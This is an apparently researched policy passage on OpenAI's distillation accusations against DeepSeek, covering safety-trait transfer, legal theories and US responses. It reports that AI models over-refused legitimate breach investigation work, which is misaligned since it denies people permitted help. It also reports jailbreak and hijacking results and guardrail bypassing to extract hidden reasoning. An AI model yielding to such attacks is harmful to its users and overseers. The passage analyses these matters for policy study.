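Here t is the share of harmful requests that the teacher answered, and s is the share that its student answered. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's share rose from 4% to 92%, while its students' share rose from 6% to 60%. The students' increase was 54 points and the teacher's was 88, so about 61% of the weakness passed on through harmless text. For Llama, the figure was 32%.

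The students of the unaltered teachers are more relevant to OpenAI's claim. The Llama student answered 2% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for its teacher, and the Qwen student answered 6%, compared with 4% for its teacher. Distillation on harmless data therefore left their safeguards almost intact. These students probably changed little because their teachers were very similar to them. König and colleagues caution that the hidden transfer may fail between models with different origins, such as GPT and DeepSeek's models.

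Other traits may also pass from teacher to student. *Imprinting* (2026) examines how models choose when a practical goal conflicts with human welfare. Students trained on correct answers to ordinary questions shifted towards safety or pragmatism, depending on the teacher. If that holds for larger models, a cautious teacher could make its student somewhat more cautious.

Developers can also distil safeguards on purpose. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers used a teacher model that refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student models learned to behave more safely without refusing harmless requests too often. OpenAI's models would be suitable teachers for a company that wants its own model to refuse dangerous requests.

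### Too little safety training?

DeepSeek may have done too little safety training, or done it badly. R1 and V3 were both trained from V3 Base, so any OpenAI text in the base model's training data affected both. Yet without a filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts more than twice as often as V3, so the difference must come from what DeepSeek did after pre-training. For example, in R1's last reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek used its general reward models, including the one for safety, for only 400 steps.

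OpenAI alleges that its outputs also went into R1's later training, so this comparison does not rule out that distillation weakened safeguards. But V3 is the model whose writing researchers found hardest to tell from GPT-4o's on one set of prompts, and its 36.4% is fairly close to GPT-4o's 30.4%, even without a filter. V3 should have been especially weak if imitating OpenAI's models removed safeguards.

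GLM-5.2 also fits the theory poorly. Its developer, Z.AI, is one of the six companies the US agencies accused of large-scale distillation. Yet CAISI's testers never managed to hijack GLM-5.2 with publicly available attacks, and it refused most malicious hacking requests even when they used a jailbreak. However, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working software exploits. If the agencies are right about Z.AI, a company can distil American models and still give its own model better protection than DeepSeek did.

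In his April memorandum, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios went further than OpenAI, writing that distillation allows foreign companies to "deliberately strip security protocols", according to ASIS International. "Strip" is misleading because a student model never receives the teacher's safeguards as a separate part that someone could remove. The student's developer has to decide whether to train new ones.

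OpenAI's argument is more convincing as a point about effort. An American company usually spends months on safety work while it develops a stronger model. A competitor that gets some of the same abilities from the finished model's answers can release its own model without doing that work. Distillation makes this neglect possible, but the competitor is still responsible for it.

### Censorship

OpenAI also complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censors subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese rules on chatbots are a much better explanation for this than distillation. Distillation can't explain the censorship because American models answer questions about both subjects, and an accurate copy would too.

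CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. In a later evaluation, CAISI called the updated R1 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, which suggests Moonshot trained it mainly to satisfy China's domestic rules. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek accounts asked Claude for politically safe answers. If so, Claude's answers may have contributed to the censorship, but only because DeepSeek requested them.

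### How dangerous are weak safeguards?

Anthropic warned the US government in 2025 that R1 would give information about biological weapons even to users who stated a harmful purpose. It did not consider this an immediate threat, according to The Decoder. CAISI's biology test measures only how often and in how much detail a model answers such questions, and the answers may be wrong or useless. Struppek and colleagues found that V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding after a jailbreak. That does not show that its answers would help someone build a weapon they could not have built otherwise.

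The danger also depends on how capable the model is. CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models, a longer lag than DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months. On difficult hacking challenges, CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score at 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. Weak safeguards matter more as new models become more capable, and DeepSeek cannot recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded.

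Refusals can also hinder legitimate security work. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) describes a company that turned to a Chinese model to investigate a breach of its systems by an OpenAI model, because American models refused too much of the work.

Someone determined to misuse an open-weight model can remove its refusals, however good they are. CAISI makes this point about open-weight models in general, and DeepSeek acknowledges that further fine-tuning could undo R1's protections. Fine-tuning could also undo those of OpenAI's gpt-oss. DeepSeek's release of the parameters matters more to such a person than whether it distilled American models. Better refusals would mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

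Hijacking is different because the victim is the person using the agent, who doesn't want to remove its protections. A business that lets a DeepSeek agent read its email is vulnerable to hijacking even if nobody has tampered with the model. CAISI's hijacking results are therefore ordinary users' most practical reason to worry about DeepSeek's safeguards, although the results have the least to do with distillation.

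## Was any law broken, and can OpenAI object to copying?

If OpenAI's account is right, DeepSeek's employees probably broke OpenAI's terms of service, and any use of false or stolen credentials may have been a crime. It is much harder to argue that training on its models' answers was theft. As far as is publicly known, nobody has sued or criminally charged DeepSeek over distillation, so no court has ruled on these claims.

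American officials still often describe the copying as theft. Rozen and Vicens (2026) reported in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* that law enforcement and intelligence officials accused the companies of copying American laboratories' intellectual property. Helen Toner testified in April at a Senate hearing titled "Stealth Stealing", but she said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each judged the activity a breach of their terms of service, "a contractual violation".

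### Contract

OpenAI's March 2023 terms forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, by Hulse, Newby and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, says that unauthorised distillation would probably break terms of this kind. To win damages, OpenAI would also have to show that DeepSeek had accepted the terms, that they were enforceable, and that the breach had cost OpenAI money.

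OpenAI can fairly easily show that anyone who opened an account accepted its terms. The law professors Henderson and Lemley (2025) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that American courts usually enforce online terms if the customer clicked to accept them, and sometimes if the sign-in page only linked to them, as ChatGPT's does. OpenAI would still need to show that an employee who signed up was acting for DeepSeek. A contract binds only the people who make it, so if DeepSeek bought a reseller's logs or downloaded a public collection of ChatGPT answers, it may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

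DeepSeek could also argue that federal copyright law overrides the clause. Contract law is mostly state law, and Congress has barred the states from creating rights equivalent to copyright. Courts disagree about when enforcing a contract would create such a right. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of data that copyright did not protect, reasoning that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. In ML Genius v. Google (2022), another appeals court ruled that copyright law barred a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, but complained that Google had broken its terms by copying the transcriptions.

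Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost identical to the Genius case, because AI companies also use their terms to control the copying of text they don't own. A federal judge in California reasoned similarly in 2024, when he rejected claims by the social network X against a company that had scraped its users' posts. OpenAI is also based in California, where the federal appeals court has not clearly taken either side.

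A judge might also refuse to enforce the clause because it restricts competition. OpenAI is free to refuse to serve DeepSeek, but courts are more suspicious of a company that offers access only if the customer agrees not to compete. California voids noncompete agreements. For these reasons, Henderson and Lemley rank such clauses as the AI terms that courts are least likely to enforce.

OpenAI would then have to prove its loss. If DeepSeek paid the normal price for the answers, the loss would be only the business that OpenAI later lost to DeepSeek's models because of distillation. Nobody has measured that amount. Collecting the money would also be difficult. DeepSeek is in Hangzhou, so an American judgment would be worth little unless DeepSeek had assets in the United States or a Chinese court agreed to enforce it. OpenAI could sue in China, but it would be asking a Chinese court to punish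 a leading Chinese company for getting around a block on Chinese users. Closing accounts is cheaper than suing and doesn't require a court's approval.

### Copyright

To claim copyright infringement, OpenAI would need to own a copyright in the text DeepSeek copied, and it probably doesn't. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register works that a machine produces without creative input from a human author. It compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a Shakespearean poem about copyright law chooses the subject and style, but the machine determines the rhymes and words. If anyone could claim authorship, it would be a customer who wrote an unusually creative prompt, and the customer here was allegedly DeepSeek.

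OpenAI's December 2024 terms also assign to the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in the output, so OpenAI has given away any rights it might have had. Anthropic assigns its rights only if the customer obeys its terms, but it would still need to have a copyright in the output before it could withhold one.

The finished student model is no easier to challenge as a copy, because a distiller never sees the teacher's parameters and, as Hulse and colleagues point out, the student may have a different architecture. Copyright law also forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. OpenAI might invoke this rule because, according to its letter to the Select Committee, DeepSeek employees bypassed guardrails to extract reasoning. But Henderson and Lemley report that the Copyright Office does not regard bypassing a model's guardrails as breaking such a lock.

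### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue someone who obtains it by improper means, which under federal law include misrepresentation and electronic espionage. The law allows reverse engineering, so a company may buy a rival's product and work out how it was made.

OpenAI sells answers to millions of customers, so an ordinary answer can hardly be a trade secret. In Harvard Law School's interview *DeepSeek, ChatGPT, and the global fight for technological supremacy*, Louis Tompros of Harvard said that sending ChatGPT rapid queries during training would not be espionage or theft of trade secrets, though it could give OpenAI grounds for legal action.

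Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a July 2026 newsletter article for software developers, makes the best case for the opposite view. It argues that the secret is the model's learned behaviour, and that each answer reveals a little of it. The closest precedent is Compulife v. Newman, in which a competitor used bots to collect tens of millions of quotes from a public insurance website. Anyone could get a single quote free, but the courts held the competitor liable because no human could have gathered the whole database that way. Legal Layer argues that using false accounts and disguised traffic would likewise make collecting a model's answers improper acquisition, even if each question was lawful.

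One weakness in the comparison is that Compulife's competitor rebuilt the database itself, record by record, whereas a student model ends up with its own parameters. Legal Layer also concedes that inferring how a product works from what it does is close to the definition of reverse engineering, and that no court has tested the theory on distillation. The argument from volume is weak against DeepSeek too, because Anthropic attributed to it less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges that Legal Layer cites.

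OpenAI's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for a trade secret than its answers, because OpenAI keeps it from customers. If DeepSeek employees used false names and tricked a model into revealing that reasoning, OpenAI could argue that it had kept the reasoning secret and that they used improper means to get it. It would still have to show what they obtained. Toner also raised the possibility that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might count as acquiring a trade secret improperly. Henderson and Lemley are more doubtful about trade secret claims in general, because they think a company's standard terms probably cannot take away the right to reverse-engineer a product it offers to the public.

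### Computer fraud and wire fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. For years, many courts applied it to people who had merely broken a website's rules. The Supreme Court ended this in Van Buren v. United States (2021), holding that someone with lawful access does not exceed it by using that access for a forbidden purpose. A customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a rival model on the answers has probably not broken this law.

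How the user got access matters more. Someone who uses a stolen API key gets in through another customer's account, which is much closer to hacking. Using a false account falls somewhere in between, because the user lies to get in but then sees only what any paying customer sees. The case is stronger if OpenAI had already banned the user, because returning under a new name evades a decision about that specific person.

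Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by lying over electronic communications. CNAS believes that using fraudulent credentials on American platforms may be both wire fraud and a breach of the hacking law, and that related payments could be money laundering. Stolen credentials again make the clearest case, because someone else is charged for the use. If the user opened an account with false details but paid in full, a prosecutor would have to explain what property OpenAI lost, and the defence would point out that OpenAI assigns its rights in the answers to its customers.

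Either charge also requires evidence about particular people. An engineer who bought access through a transfer station may not have known that the operator was using a stolen key. OpenAI has published nothing that accuses DeepSeek's employees of stealing credentials. But the Select Committee reported aliases and disguised payments, which come closer to fraud than anything in the published parts of the February memo.

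In December 2024 Microsoft tested some of these legal questions in a civil case against the operators of a transfer station that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The station's customers were making sexual deepfakes, not training models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which suggests how hard it is to bring such networks to court.

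### Why has nobody gone to court?

Prosecutors have brought cases over other ways of getting American AI technology to China. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files that mostly concerned Google's AI chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Smuggled to China* (2026) announced an indictment over more than $300 million worth of export-controlled servers. Both cases concern identifiable files or goods and a defendant whom American police could arrest, advantages that a distillation case against DeepSeek would lack.

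Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no AI developer had asked a court to enforce its terms of use. They suggest this is because a developer that lost would set a precedent against its own terms. Winning could be nearly as bad, because developers have scraped websites whose terms forbid it, and the owners of those sites could rely on the same ruling. A suit would also let DeepSeek's lawyers ask how OpenAI traced the accounts, which OpenAI has so far not disclosed.

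### OpenAI's own use of other people's work

OpenAI trained its models on other people's writing, generally without asking. The New York Times sued it over this in 2023, and OpenAI answered that the training was fair use, the rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In his March 2025 submission to the White House, Lehane argued that OpenAI's models learn patterns from existing works and make something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works".

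A student model also learns patterns from text and produces new text. If that excuses OpenAI's use of newspaper articles, it is hard to see why it should not excuse DeepSeek's use of ChatGPT's answers. DeepSeek's position is better in one respect, because ChatGPT's answers, unlike newspaper articles, probably have no copyright owner. A distiller with a paid account has also paid for each answer. OpenAI nevertheless forbids rivals to learn from its models' answers, though it asks for the freedom to learn from everyone else's work.

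Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in this on the part of AI companies generally. *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?*, by the American law firm Winston & Strawn, makes the narrower point that OpenAI's defence against the Times complicates any claim that DeepSeek stole intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry, which has an obvious interest in making the charge, has also complained of a double standard.

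The objection is convincing against the claim that DeepSeek took something OpenAI owned, but much less convincing as a defence of everything DeepSeek is said to have done.

OpenAI can reply that DeepSeek's employees, if they opened accounts, agreed not to build a competitor with its models' answers, while OpenAI made no such promise to the owners of open web pages. Courts recognise this difference. In 2024 a judge rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had scraped public Facebook and Instagram posts, because the company could reach them without logging in. But Henderson and Lemley cite press reports alleging that OpenAI trained on YouTube videos, and YouTube's terms forbid scraping. If the reports are right, OpenAI cannot consistently treat a breach of its own terms as a serious wrong. The contract argument also fails if DeepSeek got the answers from a public dataset.

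OpenAI's best objection is that the users hid their identity, because this objection does not depend on who owns the text. A man who uses a false name to get into a private library has deceived the librarian, even if he was entitled to read every book in it. But the objection is only about access, so it would justify closing accounts and perhaps prosecuting people who lied, without making R1 stolen property.

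**The result competes directly.** DeepSeek sells much the same product as OpenAI, while language models and newspapers are different products. Some case law supports this distinction. In Thomson Reuters v. Ross (2025), a judge rejected Ross's fair use defense because it had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters's material to compete with it. Two other courts soon held that training generative models on copyrighted books was fair use, and the Ross case was still on appeal in July 2026. However, the material Ross copied had a copyright owner. OpenAI also competes with publishers more directly than Lehane allowed, since a reader who gets the substance of an article from ChatGPT has less reason to visit the newspaper's site. In contract law, direct competition counts against OpenAI, because its clause is vulnerable as a ban on competing.

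National security is a reason to act against distillation in particular only so far as American outputs made DeepSeek's models more dangerous, and nobody has shown how much they did. CNAS reports that China's security services have adopted the models for military modernisation and mass surveillance, and describes a Chinese firm working on a DeepSeek-powered system with the army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. These are good reasons for a government to worry about DeepSeek, and perhaps to pass new laws, but they would be equally good if DeepSeek had trained its models without American help. Nor do they make OpenAI's treatment of authors fairer, although Lehane used national security to defend it, warning that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted work and American ones could not.

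## What has Washington done since the memo?

Between February and November 2026, US officials and lawmakers accused Chinese companies of distillation, promised to help American developers and drafted several bills. They had apparently not yet punished DeepSeek for distillation. The usual trade penalty is placement on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a US licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. By mid-October, the Commerce Department had added no Chinese AI company to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to make such listings.

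| Date (2026) | Step | Main content | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 22 April | Hearings of the Select Committee and the Senate Judiciary Committee | Testimony on the theft of American AI | Nobody |
| 22 April | House committee vote on H.R. 8283 | An assessment, a public list of attackers, optional sanctions | Nobody unless it becomes law |
| 23 April | White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Shared information, defensive practices, a search for penalties | Federal agencies |
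| 24 April | State Department cable | Warnings to other governments | American diplomats |
| 1 October | China FIREWALL Act | A ban on federal use of Chinese models | Nobody unless it becomes law |
| 22 October | AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards against distillation | Nobody unless it becomes law, and then only NIST |
| 19 November | Commerce Department rule | Licences for large-scale Chinese use of American chips abroad | Companies that need the licences |
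| 20 November | Joint report by two House committees | Findings and recommendations | Nobody |

### The April measures

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none on 22 April, according to The Lobby, a website that tracks bills. Yusuf Mahmood testified to the Select Committee on 16 April, and Helen Toner testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April.

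The White House adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, a day later. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* records that he addressed it to the heads of executive departments and agencies. It therefore puts no duty on DeepSeek or any American company. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios promised that the government would tell American AI companies who was trying to distil their models and how, help the companies coordinate, and develop defensive practices with them. On penalties, he promised only to "explore a range of measures".

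The headline of PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) is stronger than that wording supports. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, asked the White House to name the legal powers it meant to use. It also wanted the Commerce Department to consider whether distillers were using American chips abroad.

According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats on 24 April to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. President Trump later addressed the copying of AI models in NSPM-11, a memorandum on military AI. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that he directed the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with "willing private-sector companies" on protecting frontier models, which means companies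 can decline.

OpenAI's memo was at most one cause of these actions. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called NSTM-4 the first major American response to complaints from Silicon Valley companies in general. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* links the bill to Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Some details point to Anthropic in particular. The three companies the State Department named are the same three that Anthropic named in February. Kratsios's phrase "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", quoted by Asia Times, also fits Anthropic's count, while the known passages of OpenAI's memo contain no such count.

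### What the model theft bill would do

Under H.R. 8283 as introduced, the secretary of state would have 180 days to determine which organisations from China, Russia and certain other countries had extracted capabilities from closed American models. The State Department would publish the attackers' names. The Commerce Department would open a confidential channel for companies to report attacks and publish defensive advice. The president could freeze the American property of anyone identified in the assessment.

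Officials would have to show that the requests were made to train a model, but not that anyone had trained one on the outputs. The House text lets them infer this purpose from the volume and timing of requests, coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. This suits the evidence American companies have, since they see the requests but not the training. The government could also list DeepSeek without settling whether its models had learned anything from GPT.

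The bill's deadlines would exclude much of the conduct OpenAI complained about. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due by 30 June. The public list would cover only attacks in the past year, so it would leave out anything DeepSeek did in early 2026 or for R1. By 30 July, a committee of agencies would have to vote on additions to the Entity List, but only for attacks after the assessment. If the State Department used all of its 180 days, the agencies would have one month of conduct to consider. The president's power to freeze property has no such limit, so he could still use it against DeepSeek for older conduct.

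The bill's definition of an illicit account seller covers any foreign business that knowingly helps people in China get round a closed model's location rules, even if its customers are not distillers. A transfer station in Hong Kong that sold only to students would qualify, and the president could freeze its American assets. An independent station in Singapore might escape the sanctions, because they apply mainly to organisations based in, or controlled from, the listed countries. The definition would not cover an American router.

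Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but asks for changes, including a public summary of the grounds for each listing. She expects the government to rely largely on what AI companies tell it. Officials could not publish a company's confidential information without its permission, so a listing of DeepSeek might reveal no more about how OpenAI traced the accounts than the memo did.

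Maldonado also wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing. She wants Congress to distinguish the fraud the bill targets from the government's own distillation of models it has licensed. The Defense Department wants models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military work, which gives it a reason to retrain commercial models that refuse military questions.

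Just Security expects the assessment to show how much each Chinese developer depends on distillation. That would fill the largest gap in the public evidence, but the bill does not directly require it. The closest requirement is to assess the economic and security consequences of successful attacks, which officials could do without examining how any particular model was trained.

In June, Huizenga filed the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) keeps the same deadlines but puts the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. Filing an amendment does not add it to the defence bill, because the House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in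 the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Hansen's appeal for H.R. 8283 in mid-November suggests that it had still not become law.

### After Kimi K3

The release of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 in the summer moved the debate away from OpenAI and DeepSeek. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), he said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. A true watermark, which a provider plants in its model's answers beforehand, would be strong evidence that another model was trained on those answers, but Bessent may have meant something looser, such as a Chinese model that calls itself ChatGPT.

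The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026). This accusation involves different teacher and student models, so it neither confirms nor weakens the one against DeepSeek.

Fedasiuk describes Washington as split into two camps. One wants to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure, and cites theft as one reason among several. The other, largely engineers who rely on the models, denies that anything improper happened. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Nvidia benefits from this because it sells chips to people who run open-weight models. Fedasiuk himself would punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation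 itself. Proving fraud does not require showing how much a Chinese model gained, which is the weakest part of the case.

Two of the autumn proposals would restrict who may use Chinese models, but would not stop anyone from distilling American ones. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from Chinese developers, or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek and nine other Chinese companies. Zhou notes that the ban extends to models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models in large part from Chinese open-weight ones, so the ban could also cover these American models.

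The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill, would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-source developers (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

One of the bill's sponsors, Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that a rival could stay six to 12 months behind American companies for "5 to 10% of the spend". He worries that China will wait until the American market falters and then overtake it with the money it has saved. His figure implies spending 10 to 20 times less. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation multiplies the effectiveness of computing power by less than 10, so distillation alone probably could not produce that saving.

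### The House report of 20 November

Moolenaar's Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee began a joint investigation in April and published the results seven months later. They wanted to know why American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models and where those models came from, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool.

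One of the five findings in the House Homeland Security Committee report is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". This is a claim about how much Chinese developers gained, which is the hardest part of the accusation to prove. The three companies use Chinese models but did not train them, so their records are much better evidence of why Americans choose these models than of how DeepSeek built its own. In their foreword, the two chairmen attribute the evidence of false accounts to federal investigations, and they list the September advisory among their sources, but the agencies had not measured this gain either.

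According to the same finding, American companies are also to blame for helping to supply data used to train Chinese models. Rules against false accounts would not stop these companies from selling such data openly.

The committees grouped their recommendations under five aims:

- building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models
- finding out where Chinese models are already in use
- sharing information about threats and strengthening defences
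- imposing costs on illicit extraction
- setting lasting rules and working with allies

The chairmen gave about five pages to sharing and defences, but only about one to penalties for extraction. They were at least as worried about dependence as about copying, and compared Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

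### How much did OpenAI get?

OpenAI wanted shared intelligence, common defensive practices, an end to loopholes at routers, and limits on Chinese developers' access to American computing and payments. Washington has done the most on sharing intelligence. It promised to do so in NSTM-4, and in September three agencies published some of what they knew. American developers also exchange data with each other, but antitrust law still makes their lawyers cautious.

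Just Security proposes extending to distillation a remedy that has worked for cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress put a similar protection into law a year later. The agencies could say the same about sharing information on distillation, and Congress could then add that protection to the 2015 law. The law needs renewing first. It was due to expire in December 2026, and the House's defence bill would extend it to 2035, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

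The White House has promised action on defensive practices, and a bill would create voluntary standards for them. OpenAI has gained little on routers, since H.R. 8283 would not cover American ones. Washington also has not cut Chinese AI developers off from American payment systems, which would probably require the property-blocking sanctions that Bessent threatened.

Since 19 November, the Commerce Department has used a licensing rule to restrict Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI can claim little credit for the rule, which targets companies that use Nvidia's processors without importing them. They could get around the chip controls this way even if nobody distilled anything.

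David Sacks, who made the first public accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025, suggested in the autumn that the companies' own defences could reduce the need for immediate government action. Zhou points out that his remarks were not official policy, but they are consistent with what the government has done so far.

### Beijing's answers

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American accusations in July and again in September, when it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. State media also objected to possible penalties in July, as the title of China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) indicates.

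The ministry did not specify the countermeasures. One possibility is restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The foreword to the joint House report mentions reports that Beijing had considered this. Under such a restriction, American companies that had built products on earlier versions could keep running those versions but would miss the improvements. China would also lose some of the foreign influence that its open models bring.

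The American and Chinese governments have discussed distillation without any visible result. The Next Web noted that Kratsios issued NSTM-4 three weeks before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for 14 May. The July meetings in Chengdu between American commerce officials and Chinese regulators produced no concrete commitment.

Just Security argues that optional sanctions give American negotiators leverage because a president can offer to withhold them, which he couldn't do if they were automatic. But the same discretion would let a president drop the distillation issue in exchange for something he wanted more, such as a trade concession, and Beijing would then have less reason to believe the next threat.

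### Sanctions and export rules

Putting DeepSeek on the Entity List would probably affect its supply of chips more than its access to GPT. Export law mainly covers goods, software and technical information that leave the country. When someone in Hangzhou queries GPT, the model stays on a server run by OpenAI or a cloud provider and only the answer goes abroad, so the query may not count as an export of the model. H.R. 8283 would not settle this question, because it keeps the existing legal definition of an export. OpenAI already refuses Chinese customers, and a developer that hides its identity to get around that ban can get around a government ban in the same way.

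The Commerce Department put Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, on the Entity List in January 2025 for reasons other than distillation. In September 2026, US agencies accused it of large-scale distillation. According to the joint House report, an American developer found that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The listing may have raised Z.AI's costs, but it did not prevent the alleged distillation or the company's progress.

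Sanctions that block property would reach further, because they would bar Americans from doing any business with the company. Just Security warns that this would affect payments, hosting and licences, and would raise hard questions for American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. For example, a start-up that runs DeepSeek's V4 on its own servers pays DeepSeek nothing, but its lawyers would still have to decide whether using the model under DeepSeek's licence counted as dealing in DeepSeek's property. The government could settle that question in advance by issuing a general licence, and could give companies time to end other arrangements.

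IAPS also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions against foreigners who steal trade secrets. Officials would have difficulty showing that answers OpenAI sells to millions of customers are secret, as OpenAI would in court.

### What would customer checks cost?

To keep sanctioned developers out, American routers and cloud companies would need to know who their customers are. Just Security, which supports sanctions, accepts that the burden would be significant, and industry groups have objected to it.

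The direct cost may be modest. Suppose a router with 500,000 customers pays $1 for each automatic identity check, and its staff spend 20 minutes on each of the 2% that fail. The first round would cost $500,000 and take about 3,300 hours of staff time, which is less than two full-time employees work in a year. This would be a negligible burden for OpenAI but might be significant for a small router. Both would also lose honest customers who could not or did not want to prove their identity.

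Checks would make distillation more expensive but not impossible. If they raised the price of a usable account from $5 to $50, the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic counted would cost $1.2 million instead of $120,000. That might deter a university group. A large company could pay it, but would have to pay again whenever a provider closed the accounts. Checks also wouldn't stop people from using stolen credentials, because the account's real owner has already passed the checks.

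The case for customer checks is stronger for routers, which have less reason than OpenAI to look for distillers but hold the only records of who sent each request. A narrower rule might require routers to keep customer records and hand over those connected with a suspected campaign. This would cost less than checking every customer thoroughly, but developers would learn who was responsible only after the distillers had obtained the outputs.

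### Do chip controls make distillation matter less?

Supporters of H.R. 8283 describe distillation as a way around the chip controls. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the think tank FDD, says China distils closed American models "instead of training its own". This is wrong about DeepSeek, which had to pre-train V3 itself regardless of anything it took from OpenAI. Reuters' November investigation, as published by Deccan Chronicle, said more cautiously that distillation could undercut the controls.

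The earlier example of a steady lag shows how distillation and chip controls interact. The leader's effective computing power grew tenfold a year and the follower had a tenth of it, so the follower was 12 months behind. A threefold gain from distillation cut that lag to about six months. The table shows the follower's lag with and without distillation if new controls take away half its chips.

| Rival's chips | With distillation | Without distillation |
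|---|---|---|
| All | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 10 months | 16 months |

With these made-up values, losing half its chips delays the rival by almost four months whether or not it distils. Distillation offsets some of the effect of chip controls, but the controls still work. In practice, a developer short of chips would have more reason to buy answers from someone else's model, so stricter controls could also increase distillation.

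Early signs suggest that restrictions on distillation and on computing both slow Chinese developers. Z.AI has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, and that the new computing rule could push the release into 2027, according to The Business Times. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also treats the two restrictions as a joint threat.

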